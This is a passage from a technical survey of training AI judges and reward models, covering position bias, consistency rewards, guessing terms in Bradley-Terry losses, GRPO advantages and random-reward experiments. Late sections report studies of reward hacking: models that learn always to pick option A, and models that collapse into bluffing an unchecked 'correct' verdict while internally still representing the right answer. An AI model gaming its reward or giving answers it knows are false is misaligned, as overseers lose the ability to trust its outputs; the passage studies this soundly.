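| Qwen3.6 35B | Strict | 0 | 79.4% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3.8 | Neutral | 0 | 90.7% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3.8 | Strict | 0 | 89.7% | 85.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Neutral | 2 | 89.2% | 85.3% |
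| gpt-oss-120b | Strict | 0 | 86.8% | 82.4% |

With the strict prompt, two judges passed the clone test but failed the utility test, though Qwen3.6 missed the threshold by only half a point. With the neutral prompt, gpt-oss-120b passed the utility test, choosing the better answer more often than most judges, but failed the clone test. It expressed a preference in two of the 102 clone pairs, so the upper bound on its preference rate was 6%, too high to pass.

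The utility test is needed because a judge that called every pair a tie would get a perfect score on clones. Over 204 comparisons between a better and a worse answer, the strict prompt raised Qwen2.5's ties from 1 to 67 and reduced its wrong choices from 35 to 16. A developer who cares more about avoiding wrong verdicts than about getting a verdict on every pair might prefer the strict prompt, even though it failed.

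Exact copies are also easy to recognize, so the clone test can miss guesses on ordinary pairs. Llama 3.1 8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical text. But when two answers met the same requirements in different words, it nearly always picked the same position, as described earlier. Qwen2.5 14B also passed on all 40 copies. After the order was swapped, it picked the same position again on 32 of 60 reworded pairs and the same answer again on 27. An evaluator who relied on the order swap would count those 27 as firm judgments, although neither answer met more of the requirements.

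Other judges did better with differently worded answers. Usami and colleagues asked three of them, including gpt-oss-120b, to compare short programs that were written differently but gave the same results. Both prompts told the judges to ignore style, length and efficiency. All three judges declared a tie on all 96 pairs, in both orders and with both prompts.

### Paying only for being right twice

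Developers can also use the order swap in training. Whitehouse and colleagues trained their J1 judges with GRPO on 22,000 synthetic pairs, putting both orders of each pair in the same batch. Their main models got a reward of 1 for each correct verdict. In a variant with what they call a consistency reward, the judge got 1 only if its verdicts in both orders were correct, not merely consistent.

This halves what a coin-flipping judge earns, but it treats other ways of guessing differently:

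| What the judge does without information | Average reward per verdict, ordinary | Average reward, right in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a fresh coin | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always picks the first answer | 0.5 | 0 |
| Follows an irrelevant feature of the answers | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The consistency reward removes any benefit from habitually favoring the answer in one position. But a judge that can't identify the better answer would double its reward by always choosing, say, the longer one instead of guessing at random, even if length is unrelated to quality.

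The 8-billion-parameter judge was tested on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of 12,700 pairs with checkable answers, and on 350 pairs from JudgeBench.

| Training | PPE: accuracy over both orders | PPE: right twice | PPE: split | JudgeBench: accuracy over both orders | JudgeBench: right twice | JudgeBench: split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.1 8B) | 54.4% | 30.2% | 44.1% | 54.9% | 32.3% | 37.4% |
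| One random order per pair | 58.0% | 38.3% | 36.7% | 53.9% | 36.6% | 32.9% |
| Both orders | 58.8% | 39.1% | 36.8% | 57.3% | 42.0% | 27.7% |
| Both orders, consistency reward | 58.3% | 43.9% | 28.7% | 58.5% | 45.4% | 26.0% |

On PPE, the consistency reward raised the share of pairs judged right twice by 4.8 points and cut splits by 8.1 points, but accuracy fell by half a point. The difference between right-twice and wrong-twice pairs always equals the formula score, so if accuracy doesn't rise, wrong-twice pairs must increase by at least as much as right-twice ones. Subtracting the right-twice and split shares from 100% gives a smaller increase in wrong-twice pairs, from 24.1% to 27.4%. The published shares don't quite add up, perhaps because some outputs contained no valid verdict. The judge contradicted itself less but was no better at telling good answers from bad ones. On JudgeBench,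 accuracy rose by 1.2 points, or about four pairs.

Training with ordinary rewards on both orders improved the 70-billion-parameter judge's discrimination, raising its single-order accuracy on PPE from 65.7% to 72.9%. Adding a negative reward for wrong verdicts made almost no difference to the smaller judge on that benchmark (59.1%, compared with 59.2% without it).

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge that reads one answer at a time and scores it from 0 to 10. Order can't affect its scores, but two answers can tie. The 8-billion-parameter version was right on 53.8% of PPE pairs and tied on 9.4%. The paper presents this as better than the pairwise judge, which was right in both orders on 43.9%. But this comparison counts all of the single-answer judge's lucky guesses, and only those of the pairwise judge that survive a swap. Subtracting the percentage wrong from the percentage right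 makes the judges almost equal, with 17.0 for the single-answer judge, 17.6 for the pairwise judge with ordinary rewards and 16.6 for the pairwise judge with the consistency reward. On JudgeBench, the single-answer judge led the better pairwise judge 23 to 17, though 350 pairs are too few to be sure of the lead.

### Comparing the two orders with each other

GRPO trains a judge using only the differences in reward within a group of judgments, and it normally puts the two orders of a pair in separate groups. Suppose a judge always picks the first answer and writes 16 judgments for each order. All 16 are right and get a reward of 1 when the better answer comes first, and all 16 are wrong and get 0 when it comes second. Rewards don't differ within either group, so they provide no signal to correct the judge's bias toward the first answer.

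Xu and colleagues' method puts all 32 judgments in one group. The average reward is now 0.5, with 16 judgments above it and 16 below. Training makes the judge more likely to choose the first answer in one order and less likely in the other. The two effects on the habit cancel out, so the judge can improve only by responding to what the answers say. A coin-flipping judge still earns rewards for lucky guesses, and it gains much less from pooling because each of its groups already contains right and wrong verdicts before pooling.

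The method also makes the ordinary comparison within each order and adds the resulting credit to the pooled credit. Suppose the judge is right in 12 of 16 judgments when the better answer comes first, but in only 4 of 16 when it comes second. In the pooled group, every correct verdict earns 1 standard deviation of the rewards. Within the separate groups, a correct verdict earns 0.58 in the easy order and 1.73 in the hard one. The totals are 1.58 and 2.73, so the judge learns most from the rare correct verdicts that go against its habit of favoring the first answer.

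Xu and colleagues started from an existing judge, CompassJudger 7B, and trained it on about 10,000 pairs. They count a judge as accurate on a pair only if it is right twice. Adding half of the splits gives its ordinary accuracy:

| Training | JudgeBench: right twice | JudgeBench: same answer twice | JudgeBench: implied accuracy | Reasoning benchmark: right twice | Reasoning benchmark: same answer twice | Reasoning benchmark: implied accuracy |
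|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 68.9% | 64.7% | 37.7% | 68.6% | 53.4% |
| GRPO, one order per pair | 52.0% | 73.4% | 65.3% | 41.3% | 75.5% | 53.6% |
| GRPO, both orders separately | 51.7% | 77.7% | 62.9% | 42.0% | 78.0% | 53.0% |
| Pooled comparison only | 49.1% | 69.4% | 64.4% | 38.0% | 68.6% | 53.7% |
| Pooled and separate comparisons | 56.9% | 81.1% | 66.3% | 45.0% | 80.5% | 54.8% |

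The full method gave the best results on every measure and took half as long to train as the version in the third row. The pooled comparison alone achieved almost nothing, which Xu and colleagues attribute to its giving too little credit to correct verdicts in the order the judge finds harder. With 16 judgments in the pooled group instead of 32, the judge was right twice on only 40.9% of the reasoning benchmark, while increasing the group to 64 brought no gain over 32. Outside reasoning, the training lowered agreement with a set of human judgments about helpfulness and safety from 83.3% to 77.8%.

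Most of the improvement was again in consistency. The share of pairs the judge got right twice rose by more than 7 points on both benchmarks, but its implied accuracy rose by only about 1.5 points, and sampling luck could explain a gain that small on either benchmark alone. Of the splits that disappeared, about 62% became right-twice pairs and the rest became wrong-twice pairs. That 62% is somewhat more than the half expected if the judge had just settled on arbitrary answers.

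*MJ1* (2026) combines the two approaches for a judge of images and text, using a consistency reward and a pooled group of 32 judgments and their 32 swapped counterparts. Judges trained in these ways are less likely to pass a position bias on to the models they train. But their splits become a less useful warning that they are unsure about a pair, because a trained judge may be just as unsure and still give the same wrong answer in both orders.

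## What happens when a guessing term is built into the reward model?

The guessing floor in an item response model describes how often a weak judge is right. A developer can add a similar term to the reward model to represent how often the person or AI judge who labelled the pairs chose at random. With this term, training largely ignores labels that the reward model gives a very low probability. This limits the damage from a labeller's slips, but it also reduces the influence of correct labels that would fix the reward model's mistakes.

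### A floor and a ceiling

Suppose the labeller tosses a coin on a share $\alpha$ of the pairs and follows the Bradley-Terry model on the rest. The probability that the labeller prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ is then

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\alpha}{2} + (1 - \alpha)\,\sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, use this formula for contests of all kinds and call $\alpha$ "luck". With $\alpha = 0.1$, the probability stays between 5% and 95%, however far apart the scores are.

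The 3PL puts a floor on the probability of a correct answer but lets it approach 1, because a strong enough judge is always right. In the reward model, swapping $i$ and $j$ must turn $P$ into $1 - P$, so a 5% floor for the worse answer means a 95% ceiling for the better one.

The two models also describe different kinds of guessing. Under know-or-guess, a labeller guesses on the pairs that are too hard. In the random-choice model, a labeller is equally likely to guess on any pair, including easy ones. The Bradley-Terry model already predicts about 50% when two scores are nearly equal, so guesses on close pairs hardly need an extra term. Adding $\alpha$ lets the model also account for errors on easy pairs, such as misreading the question or pressing the wrong key.

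A high error rate therefore does not justify the term by itself. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) calculate that labellers who follow the plain model would pick the better of two random answers only 67.5% of the time if the answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1. In an experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels drawn from the plain model differed from the noise-free ones, but the paper's predicted scaling trend still held.

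### Christiano's 10%

The random-choice term dates from the early days of training on human preferences. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players by asking people which of two video clips showed better behavior. The clips lasted one or two seconds, and contractors typically took three to five seconds to answer. When fitting the reward model, the researchers assumed a 10% chance that the person responded uniformly at random, reasoning that people have a constant probability of making an error, even when one clip is far better.

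A random response is right half the time, so this amounts to a 5% error rate on the easiest pairs. The contractors could also call two clips equally good or impossible to compare, which meant they didn't have to guess when they were unsure.

Christiano and colleagues say that their modifications to the basic method helped in early experiments, but none of the six variations they report removes the 10% guessing assumption. Those comparisons also used synthetic labels that always matched the true reward, so there were no labeling errors for the guessing term to account for. Later work often left the term out. For example, *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, fits the plain Bradley-Terry model.

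### Which labels lose influence

Training lowers the loss $-\log P$ for each label. Let $d$ be the score of the answer the labeller preferred minus the score of the other. Writing $\sigma$ for $\sigma(d)$, the slope of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial d}\left(-\log P\right) = -\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\sigma(1-\sigma)}{P} = -(1-\sigma) \times \frac{(1-\alpha)\,\sigma}{\alpha/2 + (1-\alpha)\,\sigma}$$

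The first factor on the right is the slope in the plain model. The second is the probability, given the current scores, that the labeller wasn't choosing at random. Each label thus pulls on the scores in proportion to how likely it is to be a real preference:

| Gap $d$ in favor of the preferred answer | Pull without the term | Probability of a real preference, $\alpha = 0.1$ | Pull with the term |
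|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 94% | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 90% | 0.45 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 83% | 0.61 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 46% | 0.44 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 11% | 0.11 |
| −8 | 1.00 | 0.6% | 0.006 |

In the plain model, a label's gradient grows as the reward model's prediction moves further from the label. With the random-choice term, the gradient is largest at a reward gap of about −1.5 and shrinks as the gap becomes more negative. At −5, it takes about nine labels to match the gradient of one label in the plain model.

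The guessing term reduces the influence of labels that contradict a confident reward model, which helps if those labels are wrong and hurts if the model is wrong. Suppose the longer answer is preferred in 95 of 100 pairs, and the reward model scores it 5 points higher in every pair. Without the guessing term, the 95 labels push this lead up with a total gradient of 0.6, while the five exceptions push it down with a total gradient of 5.0, so the lead shrinks until it reaches 2.9. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the gradient from the exceptions is only 0.5, less than that from the other 95 labels, so the lead keeps growing.

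If the five exceptions are mistakes, the term has worked as intended. But they could equally be pairs where a short, correct answer beat a long, wrong one, in which case the reward model would be discarding the only evidence that length isn't what people want. The formula treats both cases the same because it uses only the gap and the label. The outcome depends heavily on what the reward model learns first, because at the start of training, when the gaps are near zero, the term only weakens every label by a tenth.

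The guessing term also assumes that errors don't depend on the answers. An AI judge that picks the longer answer whenever it is unsure breaks this assumption. Its errors all favor the longer answer, and the reward model can fit them by scoring longer answers higher.

For a single pair taken alone, the random-choice term $\alpha$ changes the size of the gap but not its direction. If labellers prefer one answer 90% of the time, the fitted gap is 2.2 without the term and 2.8 with it. Formula scoring rescales scores in the same way. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order, at least when developers use it to choose among sampled responses. The term can change the order only because a reward model uses the same parameters for all pairs, so reducing one label's influence increases the relative influence of the others.

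### Estimating the share of random choices

Developers could estimate $\alpha$ instead of assuming 10%, but they would need pairs in which one answer is much better than the other. When two answers are close in quality, a labeller who sometimes chooses at random looks just like one who is slightly less sensitive to quality. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a gap of 1 gives a 70.8% chance of preferring the better answer. A plain Bradley-Terry model with all gaps reduced by 11% gives 70.9%. The predictions differ noticeably only at large gaps. At a gap of 5, the model with guessing predicts 94.4% and the plain model predicts 98.8%.

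Jerdee and Newman estimated luck and sensitivity together on data ranging from Scrabble tournaments to dominance contests among hyenas. They found little sign of luck in most sports and games beyond what closely matched players would produce, but often found some in social hierarchies. Their players met many opponents, whereas in reward modeling, as Sun and colleagues point out, an answer is typically compared only once, so we can't use repeated contests to identify which results were flukes.

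### Three responses to the same noise

Choosing at random on 10% of pairs has the same effect as reversing 5% of the labels that the Bradley-Terry model would produce. Developers can allow for reversed labels with several methods, which treat suspicious labels very differently. Many of these methods were designed for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on labelled pairs without a separate reward model. The DPO loss has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss, but the gap between the two answers' scores depends on how much training has raised the probability of each answer.

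Label smoothing treats every label as 95% right and 5% wrong. The debiased loss, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives for a known error rate $\epsilon$, subtracts the expected contribution of the reversed labels:

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(d) - \epsilon\,\ell(-d)}{1 - 2\epsilon}, \qquad \ell(d) = -\log\sigma(d)$$

Averaged over random reversals, this equals the loss that correct labels would have given. Assuming the same 5% of reversed labels, the methods pull on the scores as follows:

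| Loss | Pull at a gap of −5 | Pull at 0 | Pull at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Random-choice term | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Label smoothing | 0.94 | 0.45 | −0.04 |
| Debiased loss | 1.05 | 0.56 | 0.06 |

Label smoothing leaves the suspicious label almost at full strength. It mainly prevents overconfidence, by pushing the gap back down once it exceeds 2.9. The debiased loss makes the suspicious label slightly stronger. That loss is correct on average over many labels, but it makes each wrong label more harmful. Only the random-choice term makes training ignore the suspicious label.

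Symmetric losses, which *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) applies to reward modeling, avoid the need to know the error rate. In a symmetric loss, $\ell(d) + \ell(-d)$ is a constant $C$. With a share $\epsilon$ of labels reversed at random, the expected loss is

$$(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(d) + \epsilon\,\ell(-d) = (1 - 2\epsilon)\,\ell(d) + \epsilon C$$

so the noise rescales the loss without moving its minimum, provided that fewer than half of the labels are reversed. The simplest example, $1 - \sigma(d)$, has a pull of $\sigma(1-\sigma)$. The random-choice term approaches the same shape as $\alpha$ nears 1, so this loss, too, nearly ignores labels that the model strongly rejects.

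Other methods estimate an error rate for each pair. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), a label with an estimated 50% chance of being reversed has no influence, and one with a higher chance counts as evidence for the opposite preference. Random guessing cannot justify treating a label as reversed, because random guesses are wrong only half the time. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reviews eight earlier noise-robust methods and notes that their theory concerns the trained model or the optimization, not which labels are wrong.

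### How much harm do random labels do?

Reward models can tolerate many random labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), randomizing half of the training labels lowered average accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 75.7%, and randomizing all of them lowered it to 53.2%. A random label is right half the time, so randomizing half of the labels would have reversed about a quarter of them.

*PaTaRM* (2025) instead tests a generative reward model on reversed labels, which makes the same percentage of noise much more severe. Reversing half of the labels destroys all the information in them, just as replacing every label with a coin toss would. The paper's ordinary Bradley-Terry model fell to chance at that level. PaTaRM stayed much more accurate, but it can't have learned what people prefer from such labels, so its remaining accuracy must come from elsewhere, such as the underlying language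 model's abilities or the written criteria it uses.

PaTaRM reached a higher peak with 10% to 20% of labels reversed than with none reversed. The paper suggests that mild noise disrupts shortcuts. That is possible, but a difference between two peaks is weak evidence, because the highest point on a training curve is partly due to luck.

Noise may do more harm in other settings. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), a paper on learning behavior from preferences, cites earlier findings that 10% label error can significantly degrade performance. It also gives the rate of disagreement among human labellers as about 25%. Much of that disagreement could be what the Bradley-Terry model already predicts for pairs that are nearly equal.

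The experiments with arbitrary and reversed labels varied the label noise, not the random-choice term. They show how much there is to gain from handling bad labels well, but not whether this term would produce that gain.

### When inconsistency isn't random

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, fitted the random-choice term to the choices of seven open-weight language models. They included it because models often refuse to choose in difficult cases or say they are picking at random. The models compared jokes, people to sacrifice in a car accident, the populations of US cities and the half-lives of isotopes, with 50 items in each task. The researchers asked about every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four versions of the prompt.

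The researchers first tested whether a single ranking plus noise could explain the results. Under a single ranking, a model that usually prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C at least as strongly as it prefers A to B or B to C. The random-choice term can't break this rule, because it shrinks every preference towards 50% by the same factor. Yet gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. For every model and task tested with the prompt and order held fixed, such violations were more common than a single noisy ranking would produce.

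Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings, each with its own $\alpha$. For each choice, the model draws one of the rankings and follows it unless the choice is random. To test the model, they hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the results from the rest. The mixture matched or beat single-ranking models, with and without the random-choice term, in most cases. The gains were largest for half-lives and the accident dilemmas.

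A mixture of rankings can look like guessing. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its rankings, which together governed 41% of its choices, but 41st in its dominant ranking. Against a middle-sized city, the model would therefore pick Denver somewhat less than half the time, which is close to random choice. Fitting a single ranking with a random-choice term could attribute these choices to guessing, even though each of the model's rankings gives Denver a definite position.

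Chawla and colleagues report no fitted values of $\alpha$ for the real models, so the study doesn't show how often those models chose at random. In simulations with five rankings, the method consistently underestimated $\alpha$. The mixture also doesn't explain every result. For Gemma 4 31B, the fit produced a single ranking of the accident victims, even though the earlier test had found more violations there than a single ranking allows.

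### A reward based on item response theory

A developer can also use an item response model to calculate the reward. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, do this for tasks in which an AI judge checks each response against a list of criteria. Ordinarily the reward is the share of available points that the response earns. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, treats the responses as candidates and the criteria as test questions. It assumes that a response of quality $z$ satisfies criterion $j$ with probability

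$$P_j = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

where $b_j$ is the criterion's difficulty and $a_j$ its slope. A small network predicts both from the text of the prompt and the criterion. The reward for GRPO is the value of $z$ that best explains all of the verdicts, given a bell-curve prior.

This formula has no guessing term, and it gives large rewards for unlikely successes. If a response had a 10% chance of satisfying a criterion, satisfying it moves the estimate of $z$ nine times as much as failing it would. A response that the judge passed by mistake would therefore earn a large reward. Adding a guessing floor of 0.1 would cut the ratio to about four.

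Training Qwen3.5-4B with this reward gave an average criterion score 1.7 points higher than GRPO with ordinary points. For two other models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each condition had only one training run, so the 1.7-point gain could partly reflect luck. The item response formula alone did not produce the gain. When the researchers fixed all slopes at 1 and set the difficulties from observed pass rates, the score was at most about 0.2 points above ordinary GRPO.

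Yazdani and colleagues tested a guessing term for predicting verdicts, but not for training. They measured how often the model gave a satisfied criterion a higher probability than an unsatisfied one. The figure was 86.4% with difficulty alone, 87.1% with slopes added, 87.0% with a floor as well, and 86.6% with both a floor and a ceiling. These fits included the verdict being predicted. When the researchers hid that verdict, varying the slopes raised the figure only from 79.4% to 79.5%.

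The floor thus added nothing here, but these verdicts contained little guessing for it to capture. A written response seldom meets a specific criterion by accident, and the judge was consistent. When it gave three verdicts on the same question, only 1.27% of the verdicts differed from the majority. The result may not carry over to pairwise judging, where a guess is right half the time.

The researchers also deliberately corrupted the verdicts and measured how closely the resulting training signal matched the one from clean criterion scores. They fitted the difficulties and slopes separately to each list of criteria. At a corruption level of 20%, the item response reward beat the plain share of satisfied criteria by 5.1 points when the errors fell on 30% of the criteria. It was 0.8 points worse when random errors were spread over all of the criteria, and 1.2 points worse when the judge was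 too lenient towards longer responses. Although the comparison somewhat favors the plain share, which defines the clean signal, the results fit the model's design. The model can learn to discount unreliable criteria, but it has no parameter for a judge that favors long responses.

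## Does subtracting chance from the reward change what a judge learns?

Developers can also try to correct for guessing in the reward they use to train the judge. With the usual outcome reward of 1 or 0, a judge that guesses at random averages 0.5. Under formula scoring, the rewards would instead be 1 and −1, which would bring that average to zero. With GRPO this change has no effect on training, because the algorithm already compares each judgment's reward with those of other judgments of the same pair. A correction makes a difference only if it uses further information, such as measured error rates or the verdicts of other judges.

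### Why the constants cancel

Suppose the judge writes $G$ judgments of a pair and earns the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. GRPO gives judgment $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

where $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. Training makes the words of a judgment more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, in proportion to its size.

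Now replace every reward $r_i$ with $a r_i + b$, where $a$ is positive. The average becomes $a\mu + b$ and the standard deviation becomes $as$, so the new advantage is

$$\frac{(a r_i + b) - (a\mu + b)}{a s} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s} = A_i$$

Changing the rewards from 1 and 0 to 1 and −1 sets $a = 2$ and $b = -1$. The formula score for four options gives 1 and −1/3, so $a = 4/3$ and $b = -1/3$. Any two rewards have this form as long as the correct verdict gets the larger one, so in a forced choice no fixed rewards for right and wrong verdicts can change the advantages. *ViRA* (2026) proves that this holds even when the constants differ from group to group. Subtracting a separate lower asymptote for each pair, taken from an item response model, would therefore not change the advantages either.

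Take a group of eight judgments, five of them correct:

| Reward for correct and wrong verdicts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.625 | 0.484 | 0.775 | −1.291 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.25 | 0.968 | 0.775 | −1.291 |
| 2 and 0 | 1.25 | 0.968 | 0.775 | −1.291 |

Developers use all three schemes. *F-GRPO* (2026) gives 0 and −1 as typical rewards for a wrong answer, and *FairJudge* (2026) pays its pairwise judge 2 or 0. (Implementations often add a tiny number to $s$ to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the cancellation very slightly inexact.)

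A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. The advantages in the example are then 0.375 and −0.625 with rewards of 1 and 0, and twice as large with rewards of 1 and −1. Every pair's contribution doubles, so only the step size changes. If the training objective also penalizes the judge for drifting from its starting point, that penalty counts for half as much relative to the reward. A developer could adjust the step size or the penalty weight directly, without correcting for chance.

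The points for right and wrong rankings start to matter when the reward has more than two possible values. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge that gets 4 points for ranking a pair correctly, loses points for poorly calibrated scores and gets −8 if its verdict is unreadable. Subtracting 4 points for a wrong ranking would make calibration less important relative to correctness. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that rescaling one of several rewards in a sum can reverse which response GRPO favors.

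Some developers skip dividing by the standard deviation because it can magnify tiny differences in reward. In 78% of that judge's groups, all the judgments chose the same side, so an outcome reward alone would have taught it nothing there. The calibration penalties create small differences between those judgments' rewards, which the division would magnify. According to *ViRA*, if one response in a group of 12 earns slightly less than the other 11, its GRPO advantage is −3.32, however small the difference.

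### What a lucky verdict teaches

A lucky verdict earns the same advantage as a well-reasoned one, but this doesn't mean that training steadily reinforces the reasoning before it. Call the reasoning $z$. If the judge is equally likely to be right whatever it wrote, the advantage $A$ is independent of $z$, and the average push on the reasoning is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\nabla \log \pi(z)\big] = \mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(z)\big] = 0$$

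Here $\nabla \log \pi(z)$ is the direction to move the judge's parameters to make $z$ more probable. Its average over reasoning sampled from the judge is zero, because making some reasoning more probable makes other reasoning less probable.

But in a single group, the push is rarely zero. Suppose four of the eight judgments discuss facts, four discuss tone, and all the verdicts are coin flips. If three of the facts judgments and two of the tone judgments are correct, the advantages add up to +1.03 for discussing facts and −1.03 for discussing tone. The opposite result is just as likely on the next pair. Lucky guesses therefore add variance, which training has to average out over many pairs. Replacing 0 with −1 doesn't reduce this variance, because the advantages stay the same.

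GRPO gives a lot of weight to such pairs. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that if $k$ of $G$ responses are correct, the update on that prompt is

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G} \times (\text{average direction of correct responses} - \text{average direction of wrong ones})$$

The multiplier is 0.5 for an even split, 0.48 for a five-to-three split and zero for a unanimous group. A judge that flips a coin gives eight identical verdicts on less than 1% of pairs, while a judge that is right 95% of the time gives eight correct verdicts on 66% of them. Pairs on which the judge guesses therefore keep producing large updates after the pairs it has mastered have mostly stopped producing any.

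Training consistently pushes the verdict itself towards the gold label on each pair. If the developers shuffle the answers, the pushes towards A and B cancel out over the dataset unless the judge learns to tell the pairs apart. It may do so by finding a good reason to prefer one answer, memorizing the labels or using a shortcut.

Training favors whichever of these earns the higher average reward within the group. Suppose the judge checks the facts in half of its judgments and is right 90% of the time, and guesses in the other half and is right 50% of the time. The average reward is 0.7, so checking earns 0.2 more than average and guessing earns 0.2 less. Training therefore still moves the judge toward checking, even though many guesses are rewarded. But the difference in average reward is only 0.4, compared with 0.9 if guesses were never right, so lucky guesses do slow learning. Subtracting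 0.5 from every reward leaves that difference at 0.4.

If a judge always picks the longer answer instead of guessing, and the longer answer is right on 65% of pairs, training reinforces the shortcut. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) models success after faulty reasoning as a mixture of random guessing and a systematic preference for the correct option. Adding options makes random guesses less successful but doesn't necessarily weaken the systematic preference.

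*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) tested an extreme shortcut by using GRPO to train models on 1,266 four-option mathematics problems where the correct answer was always A. On 135 test problems with shuffled options, Qwen2.5 1.5B then chose A 99% of the time and was right on about 26%, compared with 67% for the same model trained on shuffled options. In about 29% of the always-A model's test answers, the reasoning reached the correct number but the model chose a wrong option. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly avoided the shortcut. Subtracting the 25% chance level during training wouldn't have helped, because always choosing A earned the full reward.

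### Rewards drawn at random

A lucky guess is still rewarded for matching the label. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied rewards assigned by a random draw for each response, regardless of what the response says. They prove that these rewards contain no information about which responses are correct. If someone changed the answer key and reran the training with the same random draws, the model would receive exactly the same updates, because the training never uses the key.

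Models sometimes improve even when their rewards are random. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on faulty automatic grading, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. With random rewards, two other model families gained little or got worse. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reviews conflicting findings on the subject, including evidence that the Qwen models' training data contained the test problems.

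Mao and colleagues reduced that risk by generating new arithmetic problems. They took checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B from different stages of its original training and trained each for 500 steps. The checkpoint from the end of pre-training initially got 2.5% of the problems right. Correct rewards raised its score by an average of 79.5 percentage points, and random rewards by 4.3. A slightly later checkpoint started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards, mainly because four of its eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%. Across twelve checkpoints from this later stage, the average change from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10.

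The researchers suggest some of the accidental updates strengthen useful behavior the model can already produce. In one experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The best of 32 runs overstates typical performance, but the contrast suggests the instruction contributed something the rewards couldn't.

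So a rise in a judge's accuracy during training doesn't prove that it learned from the gold labels. Comparison runs with random rewards would help show how much of the rise depends on those labels, but several would be needed because these runs vary so much.

### The same average pay, with and without a check

Two rewards can have the same average value at the start of training and still lead a model to learn very different things. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) gives the example of a model that must say whether a program is correct. If the model answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, and software can check that input. No test can fully confirm the answer "correct", so the model gets the reward for that answer without any check, even when the program is buggy.

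Suppose a bluff earns a reward of $b$, a valid proof of a bug earns $r$, and the model's attempts at a proof succeed with probability $p$. An attempt then earns $pr$ on average. In a group containing both, GRPO without the division favors attempts if $pr/b$ is above 1 and bluffs if it is below 1. This reward has three possible values ($b$, $r$ and 0), so the ratio of $r$ to $b$ matters, unlike the ratio between rewards in a forced choice with a single reward for each outcome.

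Bottman and Oblomkov tested the idea mainly on logic puzzles with the same structure. In one condition, a checker gave the reward $r$ only for valid attempts. In the other, which they call a lottery, every attempt had the same chance of receiving $r$, equal to the model's initial success rate. With $pr/b$ set at 0.95, all four models trained with the checker bluffed more at first, then recovered and gave the honest verdict on 68% to 85% of the relevant test puzzles. All the models trained with the lottery collapsed into bluffing. Training with the checker raised the success rate of attempts from 77% to about 87%, which pushed $pr/b$ above 1. The lottery rewarded valid and invalid attempts at the same rate, so making more valid attempts did not increase the reward.

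Starting below the threshold was still risky with the checker. In nine matched pairs of runs that started there, five checked models ended up honest, two were undecided and two collapsed, while all nine lottery models collapsed. Before this training, Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a simple classifier to one model's internal activations. After a collapse, the classifier could still tell the two kinds of puzzle apart, so the model could still represent the right answer even though it had stopped giving it.

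Giving proofs a much larger reward isn't a safe solution. At a ratio of 3, two code models classified only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. Dividing by the standard deviation would also move the threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that for one of their models, training would favor attempts as soon as $r$ exceeded $b$, even though some attempts fail.

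A judge trained on gold labels is in a similar position to the models with the checker. It gets some reward for guessing, but more as its judgment improves. The coin-flipper's average reward of 0.5 is therefore a poor guide to what the judge will learn, which depends more on whether better judging brings a higher reward than the available alternatives.

### Correcting for measured errors

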